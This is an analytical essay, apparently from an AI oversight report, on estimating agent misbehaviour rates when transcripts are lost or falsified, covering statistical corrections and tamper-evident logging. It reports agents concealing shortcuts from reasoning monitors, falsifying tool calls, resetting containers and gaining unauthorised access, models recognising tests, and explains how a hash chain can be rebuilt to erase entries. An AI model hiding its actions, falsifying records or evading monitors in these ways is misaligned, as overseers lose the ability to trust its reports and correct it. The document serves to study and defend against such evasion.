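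### A training penalty that hid shortcuts

An agent's reasoning can also stop being useful evidence without anyone deleting or falsifying a record. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. The model could therefore lower the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

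*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, but read nothing else, would have shown a 10% improvement even though the total rose by 26%. A dashboard that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

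Google analysed a small training run that did not feed into any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model mention shortcuts less often in the first run. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

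The transcripts from such a run could be complete and untampered, and pass any completeness check. They would still lack much of what made the Hugging Face transcripts so informative, which was that agents wrote openly about what they were trying to alter and why. A company whose monitor relies on agents' written reasoning should probably check a sample of the monitor's verdicts against the agents' actions whenever it changes its training.

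### When silence counts against a company

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why staying silent can hurt someone who could show evidence. In a simple example, sellers know the quality of their products and can either prove it or say nothing. Quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with products above 50 would do better by showing their proof. The remaining products are worth 25 on average, so buyers would then pay only 25 for a product without proof, and sellers with products above 25 would show their proof too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have no reason to speak, and buyers can treat silence as an admission of the lowest quality.

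The same reasoning applies to companies that sell agents. Suppose each company has a complete log and can publish or withhold it. If customers are sceptical enough to assume the worst about any company that withholds its log, nearly every company will want to publish, even if no law requires it.

But the argument assumes that publishing logs has no drawbacks, that nobody can lie, and that customers know the log exists. Logs can contain trade secrets, which is why OpenAI redacted some details from the Hugging Face investigation. The falsified results in those transcripts show that records can be false. And a company that says it has lost its log may be telling the truth.

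The accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined this last problem in 1985. In his model, some managers have no information to disclose, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have it.

It is possible to calculate how much cover this provides. Suppose that companies' safety scores run from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that a share u of companies have honestly lost their logs. These companies have an average score of 50. Every other company publishes its log if its score is above some cut-off t and otherwise claims a loss. Customers judge a company without a log by the average score of all such companies. At the cut-off, a company does equally well either way, so

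$$\frac{50u + (1-u)\,\dfrac{t}{100}\cdot\dfrac{t}{2}}{u + (1-u)\,\dfrac{t}{100}} = t, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{100\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

| Companies that honestly lost their logs | Share of the others that hide theirs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Even a little honest log loss therefore allows a lot of hiding. Because hiding varies roughly with the square root of honest losses, those losses have to fall a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, before hiding falls from 24% to 3%. Honest companies also suffer, because when 1% of companies have really lost their logs, customers rate every company without logs at about 9, although the honest ones average 50.

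Agents could have hidden misbehavior in a similar way in July. OpenAI's containers reset in waves for ordinary reasons, so a gap in a transcript was not suspicious in itself. If an agent could have triggered a reset at will, the resulting gap would have looked like all the others. Making containers more stable would therefore improve security as well as transcript coverage.

### Scoring every missing run as a failure

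The most sceptical policy is to count each run without a usable record as misbehaviour. Similarly, researchers who test ways to stop smoking often count people who drop out as still smoking, following the Russell Standard, a set of rules that Robert West and colleagues proposed in 2005.

The policy has an attractive property. Bad runs count as failures whether or not their records survive, and good runs count as failures only when theirs are lost:

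$$\text{rate with missing runs as failures} = p + (1-p)(1-c_0)$$

The calculated rate no longer depends on c1, the capture rate for bad runs. An agent can't lower the calculated rate by deleting the record of its misbehaviour, and the company can't lower it by neglecting the logs of bad runs. The only error comes from good runs that lose their records. If 2% of good runs do, a fleet with a true rate of 1% has a calculated rate of 2.98%, the same as the worst-case upper bound. If only 0.1% do, the calculated rate is 1.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

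The policy also corrects the earlier comparison, in which version B of an agent looked twice as safe as version A but was half as safe. Counting missing runs as failures gives version A a score of 2.98% and version B 3.96%, which is the right order. But the policy can create new mistakes. Suppose version C misbehaves in only 0.5% of runs, a quarter as often as version B, but runs in a data centre where disk faults destroy 5% of its records. It would score about 5.5% and look like the worst of the three.

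Repeating a missing run until one leaves a record brings back the original bias, though it seems fairer and some companies might prefer it. If bad runs leave a record a fifth as often as good ones, they are repeated more often, and the agent usually behaves well in the repeat. In the fleet with a true misbehavior rate of 1%, the final records would again show about 0.21%.

A harder problem is that the policy penalises missing transcripts but not falsified ones. An agent that expects to fail if its transcript is missing has less reason to delete it and relatively more reason to falsify it. Companies can also avoid the rule by running the agent from an engineer's private script, because nobody can count a run as a failure if they don't know it took place.

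The policy of automatic failure may also not deter an agent that has given up on its own score. During the Hugging Face incident, many agents that believed themselves "poisoned" volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that others would learn something useful. Wijk and colleagues describe agents recruiting such volunteers and pressing them to go ahead.

These objections are strongest when a company uses the policy to train its agents. A penalty for missing records would sometimes punish an agent for a disk fault, and it could discourage legitimate work that tends to crash a container. Google's result suggests that the agent may also learn to produce records that look acceptable. Google penalized written reasoning, so this is only an analogy, but it is reason enough to test such a penalty on a small scale first.

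The case is much better for a published rate or a release decision. The figure errs in a known direction, and by a small amount if few good runs lose their records. A company could publish it next to the ordinary safety rate and exempt losses with a proven harmless cause, which would help version C. But exemptions give agents and companies a reason to make other losses look harmless, so the proof should come from a source the agent could not have altered, such as a data centre's record of a power failure.

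## Estimating what the missing records contain

Scoring every missing run as a failure gives a company a cautious upper limit on the number of failures, but it doesn't show how many of the missing runs actually failed. To estimate that, staff need information from outside the surviving transcripts, such as the rate at which they sampled runs, a second record of the same events, or the results of a test they set up themselves. Statisticians have methods for using each kind of information. Some work regardless of why the records were lost, but others give very inaccurate estimates when an agent deliberately hides its actions.

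### Reweighting runs by their chance of selection

Suppose a company's monitor reads all 9,000 runs from the standard coding tools and finds nine bad ones. It also reads 0.2% of 100,000 other runs, which is 200 runs, and finds one bad one. Pooling the two groups gives ten bad runs in 9,200, or 0.11%. But each of the 200 runs represents 500, so the bad one should count 500 times:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 500}{109{,}000} = 0.47\%$$

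This method, inverse-probability weighting, weights each run by one divided by its chance of selection. Statistical agencies do the same when they survey businesses. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains that they usually contact every large firm but only a sample of small ones. They then give each sampled small firm a larger weight.

The weighted rate is right on average, but here nearly all of it comes from one run. If the monitor had found no bad runs among the 200, the estimate would have been 0.008%, and with two it would have been 0.93%. A 95% confidence interval is about 0.02% to 2.5%. The company could narrow it by reading more of the other runs. If it read 5,000 of them and 0.5% were bad, it would find about 25, and the margin of error would be roughly ±40% of the estimate.

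Reweighting requires every run to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Anthropic's lowest tier of monitoring sampled 0.02% of traffic inconsistently, so its runs can't be weighted reliably. A run with no transcript has no chance of selection, so reweighting can't recover it. Analysts can instead try to estimate each transcript's chance of survival from the type of task and weight by that, but this assumes that the data are missing at random.

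### Following up a random sample of missing runs

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to account for people who ignore a postal questionnaire. The survey office sends interviewers to a random sample of them and uses each answer to represent several people who never replied.

The method works well for the fleet with 20 bad runs on record and 278 runs missing. Staff choose 50 of the missing runs at random and reconstruct what happened from another source, such as network logs on a separate machine, a saved copy of the disk, or the files the agent changed. They find that 14 of the 50 were bad. If 28% of all the missing runs were bad, then

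$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{20 + 278 \times \frac{14}{50}}{10{,}000} = 0.98\%$$

The 95% interval is roughly 0.67% to 1.29%, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.20% to 2.98%.

The follow-up requires no assumption about why the records went missing. Even if bad runs are far more likely to lose their records, the estimate will be right on average because staff chose the 50 at random. If they had investigated the runs that someone complained about, they would have learned mostly about visible damage. Medical researchers call the method "double sampling" and use it when they suspect that data are missing not at random. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) gives the method's formal conditions and suggests telephone interviews as one way to reach the missing patients.

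In a study of HIV treatment in Zambia, following up on patients who had stopped coming to their clinics raised the estimated rate of death within two years from 1.9%, based on clinic records, to 7.0%. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 patients, of whom 28,111 had stopped coming. Health workers looked for a random sample of 2,892 of these lost patients by checking paper files, making phone calls and visiting their communities. They made at least three attempts to find each patient. About 17% of the lost patients had died.

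Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that every follow-up would succeed, which Neusy and colleagues call unrealistic today. In Zambia the health workers established whether a patient was alive in only 75% of cases, and between 54% and 93% depending on the clinic. The fleet would have the same problem. Suppose staff could work out what happened in only 38 of the 50 runs, and ten of those were bad. Before allowing for sampling error, the estimated rate would be about 0.93% if the other 12 runs were similar, 0.76% if none of them was bad, and 1.42% if all of them were. The unresolved runs could easily be worse than the rest, since an agent that destroyed one record may have destroyed others.

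Staff should probably investigate a few runs thoroughly rather than many runs briefly. Neusy and colleagues tested this trade-off in simulations based on real business surveys, with a fixed budget for phone calls. The best follow-up sample was about the smallest one that would use up the budget, which left enough money to keep calling each firm until it answered or refused. They also advise drawing the follow-up sample only after the first round has closed, which for agent logs means after delayed transcripts have had time to arrive.

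### Matching two incomplete records

Sometimes a company has two lists of incidents and doesn't know how many incidents are on neither. Suppose its monitor flagged 120 incidents and a network log revealed 80, with 40 on both lists. The monitor flagged half of the incidents in the network log. If it flags half of all incidents, its 120 flags imply a total of 240:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 80}{40} = 240$$

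Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 160 different incidents, so an estimated 80 are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They marked and released some animals, then checked how many of those caught later were marked. Chapman's version, which reduces bias in small samples, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives a total of 238 here, with a 95% interval of about 197 to 279.

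*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for the method. Both lists must cover the same fixed population, and analysts must be able to match cases between them reliably. The lists must also be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Agent logs could meet the first two conditions if each run has an identifier that both systems record, but the other two are much harder to meet.

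Suppose there were really 400 incidents, and in 160 of them the agent avoided both the monitor and the network log. The lists would still contain 120 and 80 incidents with 40 in common, and the formula would still give 240.

Lists can also overlap because one affects the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this could happen in Norway. When the police and labour inspectors hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it too and records it as work-related. The registers then overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too low. A company would have the same problem if its staff reported incidents mainly after seeing the monitor's alerts. Too little overlap makes the estimate too high, which can happen if a live safeguard ends runs before a second system can record them.

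Analysts can show how much the estimate depends on the assumption that the two lists are independent by varying the odds ratio between them. This ratio is an incident's odds of being on the second list if it is on the first, divided by its odds if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent.

| Assumed odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 240 |
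| 3 | 240 | 400 |
| 10 | 800 | 960 |

All four rows fit the 160 known incidents exactly. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat estimating the total as a missing-data problem, where the missing data are the cases on no list. A third or fourth list shows more patterns of overlap, but analysts must still make an untestable assumption about the cases on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that analysts who can't defend any such assumption should not publish an estimate.

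*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a weaker assumption that is sometimes easier to defend. It requires two lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded traits. If the monitor concentrates on coding and the network log covers security tests better, a company could estimate each type of task separately and add the results. This wouldn't help with agents that avoid both records within the same type of task.

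Complete agreement between two lists can be especially misleading. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The formula would then imply that the monitor missed nothing, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that employees may notice only the obvious cases. Similarly, Anthropic's wider scan for security incidents found the same four as before, but the scan and the earlier searches all depended on transcripts, so none of them could find an incident that left no transcript.

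A company can make two lists independent by creating one of them at random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call the random list an "anchor stream". They used one to estimate the number of breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, where hospitals had reported some of the cases. Researchers also drew 200 patients at random and checked their medical records. Because the draw was random, it did not depend on which cases the hospitals had reported, however selective those reports were.

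For the made-up fleet, say the company has a list of 60 bad runs from alerts and staff reports. Staff then choose 1,000 of all 10,000 runs at random, including runs with no transcript, and investigate them fully. They find ten bad runs, four of which are not on the list. Since they sampled one run in ten, those four represent about 40:

$$\hat{N} = 60 + \frac{4}{0.1} = 100$$

The 95% interval is about 63 to 137. Doerfler and colleagues assume that the check is always correct. To meet that assumption, staff would need evidence beyond the transcript, since the transcript could be false. This version takes far more work than following up 50 missing runs, but it can also find bad runs whose records were falsified or never scored.

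### How METR traced 100 messages

In the best public example of checking one agent record against another, the Hugging Face investigators compared the transcripts with the agents' shared message board.

Their first check found a serious gap. At that point they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could match only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six. It then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% to the transcripts. After allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

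OpenAI then supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned that agents had falsified tool calls only after they had this fuller set. Even a careful analysis of the first 285 transcripts could have missed this, one of the investigation's main findings.

For the second check, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages from those written between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message, trying other approaches if its first search failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. Wijk and colleagues say that six more came from agents in the set, but their breakdown lists seven, so one of the counts must be off by one. One message could not be linked to any agent.

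The messages without an exact match help explain the gaps. Three appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the relevant transcript ended, which suggests that the transcript was cut short. Two came from an agent whose container had reset. The agent later saw its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. A script probably wrote another, and one had no clear explanation.

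Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, but that those agents' transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of their activity. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 86% to 97%, based on 93 exact matches in 100. A separate estimate, based on the timing and length of container resets, put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%, which fits the message check.

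Almost everything on the board was unauthorised, so the 93% is unusually close to a direct measurement of how often misbehaviour left a record. But the 93% is a share of messages, while c1 is a share of runs. An agent that posted 500 messages counted 500 times as much towards the 93% as an agent that posted one, and an agent that never posted didn't count at all.

The board could also have been incomplete, because agents used other channels. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software-package store. The investigators judged that channels outside the store carried a small minority of the messages, but they based this on the transcripts, so an agent missing from both the board and the transcripts would not have affected their estimate.

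Some agents also tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no successful attempt and thought agents had little reason to do so. By 19 July, however, agents had administrator access to a system running the package store, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. If an agent had deleted its messages from the board and its transcript was also missing, the match rate would be too high.

### Planting events with a known answer

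A company can measure its capture rate directly by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it reaches the final tally. Suppose staff stage 50 bad runs in the fleet and the dashboard counts ten of them. That suggests the dashboard counts about 20% of bad runs, so if it shows 20 real ones, the true total is about 100. With only 50 staged runs, the 95% interval for that total is wide, roughly 60 to 200. Staging harmless runs too would let the company estimate c0.

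A planted event tests only the steps that come after the point where staff insert it. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show harmful actions. These transcripts are already in storage when the test begins, so they can't be lost in a container crash or omitted because someone used a private script. They test whether the monitor recognises misbehaviour, but not whether a real transcript would have reached storage. To test the whole process, staff would have to stage a harmless version of the misbehaviour in an ordinary container with the usual logging.

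Even tests of the monitor can leave out later stages of review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not what share of these reach a human reviewer after later filters. It recommends publishing that share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble the real ones a company fears.

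That resemblance is hard to achieve if agents can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), so models released since may well do better.

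The result shows what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider during a task that it might be a test. Some do mention the possibility unprompted. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced such awareness too often. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are lower limits on how often models recognise tests.

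Agents that recognise a planted event distort the estimate most when the event is a temptation, such as a password left where they will find it. An agent that recognises the trap may behave well, which leaves staff with nothing to measure, or misbehave openly because it thinks nothing is at stake. Suppose the fleet has 100 real bad runs, and the agents hide them so well that the company counts only 20. In tests the agents don't hide their misbehaviour, and the company counts 90% of it. The company would then divide 20 by 0.9 and estimate about 22 bad runs instead of 100.

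Scripted events avoid part of this problem because staff choose the actions. But the monitor is often an AI model too, and it might examine a transcript more carefully if the transcript looks like a test. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. A synthetic attack could therefore stand out by its style, particularly if a different model wrote it.

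### Modelling the loss

If staff have no second record to check and can't stage events, they can try to model the loss itself. James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it. Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score S. The score depends on known features X plus a random part, and the record survives if a combination of known factors Z plus another random part is above zero. If the two random parts follow a joint normal distribution, the average score among recorded runs is

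$$E[S \mid X, Z, R=1] = X\beta + \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(Z\gamma)}{\Phi(Z\gamma)}$$

The last term is the bias from lost records, where σ is the spread of the score's random part, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability. The correlation ρ is negative if unusually suspicious runs are more likely to lose their records. The model estimates β, γ and ρ, then removes the bias.

It works best when Z includes something that affects the loss of records but not the agent's behaviour. If a scheduler assigns runs to data centres at random, the reliability of each centre's disks would qualify. When centres with fewer losses have higher average scores, the missing runs were probably worse than the recorded ones. Without such a factor, the correction depends mostly on the normal distribution, which describes scores poorly when most runs are harmless and a few are very bad.

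A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to misbehaviour but does not help predict whether a record survived once the analyst knows whether the run was bad. The network device in the earlier example supplied one such variable, contact with outside addresses, which was far more common in bad runs than in good ones.

The data give a single estimate only if the variable also distinguishes bad runs from good ones well enough, a requirement called completeness. If 5% of each group had contacted outside addresses, every possible rate of misbehaviour would have fitted the data equally well.

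Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, drop the completeness requirement and estimate a range instead of a single value. They studied customer-service chats in which some customers never gave a rating. Language models read the chats and produced measures such as a predicted rating, which served as "weak" shadow variables. In experiments with real chats, using these measures narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89%. The measures could be inaccurate, as long as they were unrelated to whether a rating was missing among customers with the same true rating.

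A company could use this approach for transcripts that nobody has scored. It is less useful for lost transcripts, because Chen and colleagues still had the full chat when the rating was missing. Without the transcript, the language model would have to work from whatever remained, such as a network log or the agent's final message to the user.

Deliberate hiding breaks the main assumption. Suppose that, in the network example, the agents in the 60 bad runs without transcripts also avoided outside addresses, so that only 5% of those runs made contact, the same as for good runs. The device would then record 530 contacts instead of 575, and the formula would estimate a rate of 0.40%. The true rate is still 1%, and the transcripts alone gave 0.44%, so the correction would make the estimate slightly worse.

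### Which methods survive deliberate hiding

Following up a random sample of the missing runs is the method most robust to tampering, because an agent can't influence which runs staff investigate. To hide misbehavior, it would also have to alter the outside source, and even then staff would often list the run as unresolved, which widens the estimated range instead of making the run look clean. But a run with a falsified transcript would not be among the missing runs, so part of the sample should come from all runs, as in the anchor-stream design.

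Reweighting comes second. An agent can't defeat random selection unless it can tell which runs the monitor will read. But reweighting corrects only for the company's own sampling, not for false transcripts. In the group sampled at 0.2%, one convincing false transcript would count as 500 clean runs.

Capture–recapture ranks third because its estimate leaves out incidents hidden from both records, so the total is best treated as a minimum. It ranks above planted events because it uses real misbehaviour, including some that agents may have tried to hide. Planted events mostly measure how often misbehaviour is recorded when nobody is hiding it, so they probably give too high a capture rate.

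Selection models and shadow variables are a last resort because an agent that hides on purpose can defeat both. It can make its record go missing even in the most reliable data centre, and it can avoid whatever the shadow variable measures. The model will still produce a precise-looking answer. If the company has nothing better and can't rule out deliberate hiding, it should publish the worst-case bounds instead of a single estimate.

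## Tamper-evident logs: what they prove and what they leave out

Checking a transcript against a network log is useful only if nobody has secretly edited either one. In a tamper-evident log, changing or deleting an entry leaves an inconsistency that a reader can detect. The methods are decades old, take little computation, and work well for entries already in the log. They don't show whether every run was logged, which usually matters more when estimating a safety rate.

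### A chain of five entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

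$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function. For the agent that deleted a test, a chained log might look like this, with made-up four-digit hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task starts | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Agent reads the test file | 3fa1 | 8c07 |
| 3 | Agent deletes a test | 8c07 | d25e |
| 4 | Agent runs the remaining tests | d25e | 61b9 |
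| 5 | Agent reports success | 61b9 | e4f3 |

If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 still lists d25e as the previous hash. But the entry before it is now entry 2, whose hash is 8c07, so the check fails at entry 4. The check would also fail if someone changed "deletes a test" to "converts a test" in entry 3, because the edited entry would no longer hash to d25e.

The chain contains no secret, though, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can repair it. After deleting entry 3, they set entry 4's previous hash to 8c07, recalculate entry 4's own hash, and do the same for entry 5. The four remaining entries then pass every check. Cutting off the end is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 already form a valid chain that looks like a run that crashed early.

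In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted single entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The hash chain alone detected the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes, since that would have defeated the chain at all ten positions. The prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an entry, so rebuilding the whole log would take roughly half a second.

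### Keys that the logging machine destroys

A secret key would make the chain harder to rebuild, but an attacker who takes over the machine gets any key stored on it. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey proposed getting around this with a key that changes after every entry.

The logging machine starts by sharing a secret key, A₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses A₁ to compute an authentication code for the first entry, a kind of seal that only someone with the key can produce. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, and destroys the old one:

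$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over the machine after entry 5 gets A₆ but can't work out A₁ to A₅. To hide entry 3, the attacker would have to seal new versions of entries 4 and 5 with keys the machine no longer has. The trusted machine still knows A₁, so it can derive every later key and check every seal. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who worked on the same problem in the late 1990s, called the protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

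Schneier and Kelsey also deal with logs that someone has cut short. The logging machine tells the trusted machine when it starts a new log, and it ends each log with a closing entry. An attacker who removes entries 3 to 5 can't add a valid closing entry after entry 2, because that would require A₃, so the log visibly lacks one. A container crash can also leave a log without a closing entry, so a missing one is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

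No cryptography can stop an attacker from deleting a log, or protect entries that the machine writes after the attacker takes over. Kelsey later wrote that tamper-evident logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). This limitation is serious for AI agents because Schneier and Kelsey had in mind a machine that works properly until someone breaks in, whereas an agent that can control its own logger might misuse it from the first entry.

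They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need their method, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as the entry is created. Most companies' agents run in data centres with such connections, so sending entries immediately is probably better for them.

### Copies of the latest hash

The last hash in a chain depends on every earlier entry, so anyone with a copy of that hash can check the whole log for changes. If an outside auditor holds the last hash, e4f3, and someone alters an entry and rebuilds the chain, the auditor can detect the change because the new chain ends in a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that authorises and records agents' actions from a separate machine, lets operators save the latest hash in storage that nobody can overwrite.

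Each copy protects only the entries made before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a copy on a public blockchain after every 100 events, so at one event per second, at most the last 100 seconds of history are unprotected. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

Few AI companies need a blockchain to make their logs tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper when both sides already trust the same one. A blockchain is useful mainly in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. If outsiders are to rely on the log, however, a copy must be kept outside the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's systems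 still requires everyone to trust the operator.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a hash chain means going through all of it, which is slow for a large log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash remains, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head. As in a chain, changing any entry changes the final hash.

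With a hash tree, a reader can check one entry without the rest. Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor holds entry 3 and the tree head. The logger sends an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor uses these and entry 3 to recalculate the tree head, and if it matches, entry 3 is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, or about 27 for 80 million entries. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof for a log of that size, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

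The auditor also needs to know that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. Suppose an auditor has the tree heads from when the log had three entries and when it had seven. The logger sends five hashes, covering entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor calculates the old tree head from the first two hashes and the new one from all five. If both match, nobody has changed the first three entries. These hashes form a consistency proof, whose size also grows logarithmically.

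The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. But the proofs are useless if nobody requests them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows an entry will never be audited can change it without being detected. A company that publishes tree heads but has no auditor therefore gains very little.

### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

The largest working example of a tamper-evident log protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a certificate authority states that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked authority can issue a false certificate. In 2013, the Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper set out Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, so the bank can search for any it didn't request. *NovaFabric* (2026),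 which applies similar methods to records of agent runs, describes Certificate Transparency as the append-only Merkle log deployed "at internet scale".

A dishonest log operator could still keep two histories. The bank would see one without the false certificate, and the victim's browser would see one with it. Each history passes its own inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither reader notices anything wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated such a split at ten positions in their agent log. They detected all ten splits when they had an outside copy of the hashes and none when they didn't.

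Another defence is to use witnesses, independent organisations that ask for a consistency proof whenever the log publishes a new tree head, and sign the tree head only if it extends the last one they saw. A reader who requires several witnesses' signatures knows that those witnesses have seen the same history. Crosby and Wallach similarly have auditors exchange tree heads with each other, and assume that at least one auditor is honest. Witnesses would make it hard for a company to give a regulator one history of its AI agents' actions and a customer another.

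### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

Tamper-evident logging protects entries once the logger has committed them. It doesn't show that the logger recorded every event, or that what it recorded was true. Financial auditors have long separated these two questions, using "completeness" for whether every event is on record and "occurrence" for whether recorded events happened.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that sealing a log cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. In one history, the agent sends two approved emails, and in another, it sends the same two plus an unapproved third that it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, including its signatures and hashes, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true. Depositing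 the latest hash with an outsider doesn't help, because that hash is also identical.

Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough if the list of approvals is complete. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which the agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. They classify that email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. This may frustrate a manager who wants an answer, but it is more honest than counting the email as clean or bad.

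The same applies to a safety rate. In the made-up fleet where 80 of the 100 bad runs left no record, staff could chain and sign all 9,722 surviving transcripts and verify every link, and their safety rate would still be 0.21% instead of the true 1%. Tamper evidence does help if someone deletes a transcript after the log commits it, because staff then know a run is missing and can investigate it or include it in the worst-case bounds.

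An experiment has also shown that a sealed log can be false. An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the transcript too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

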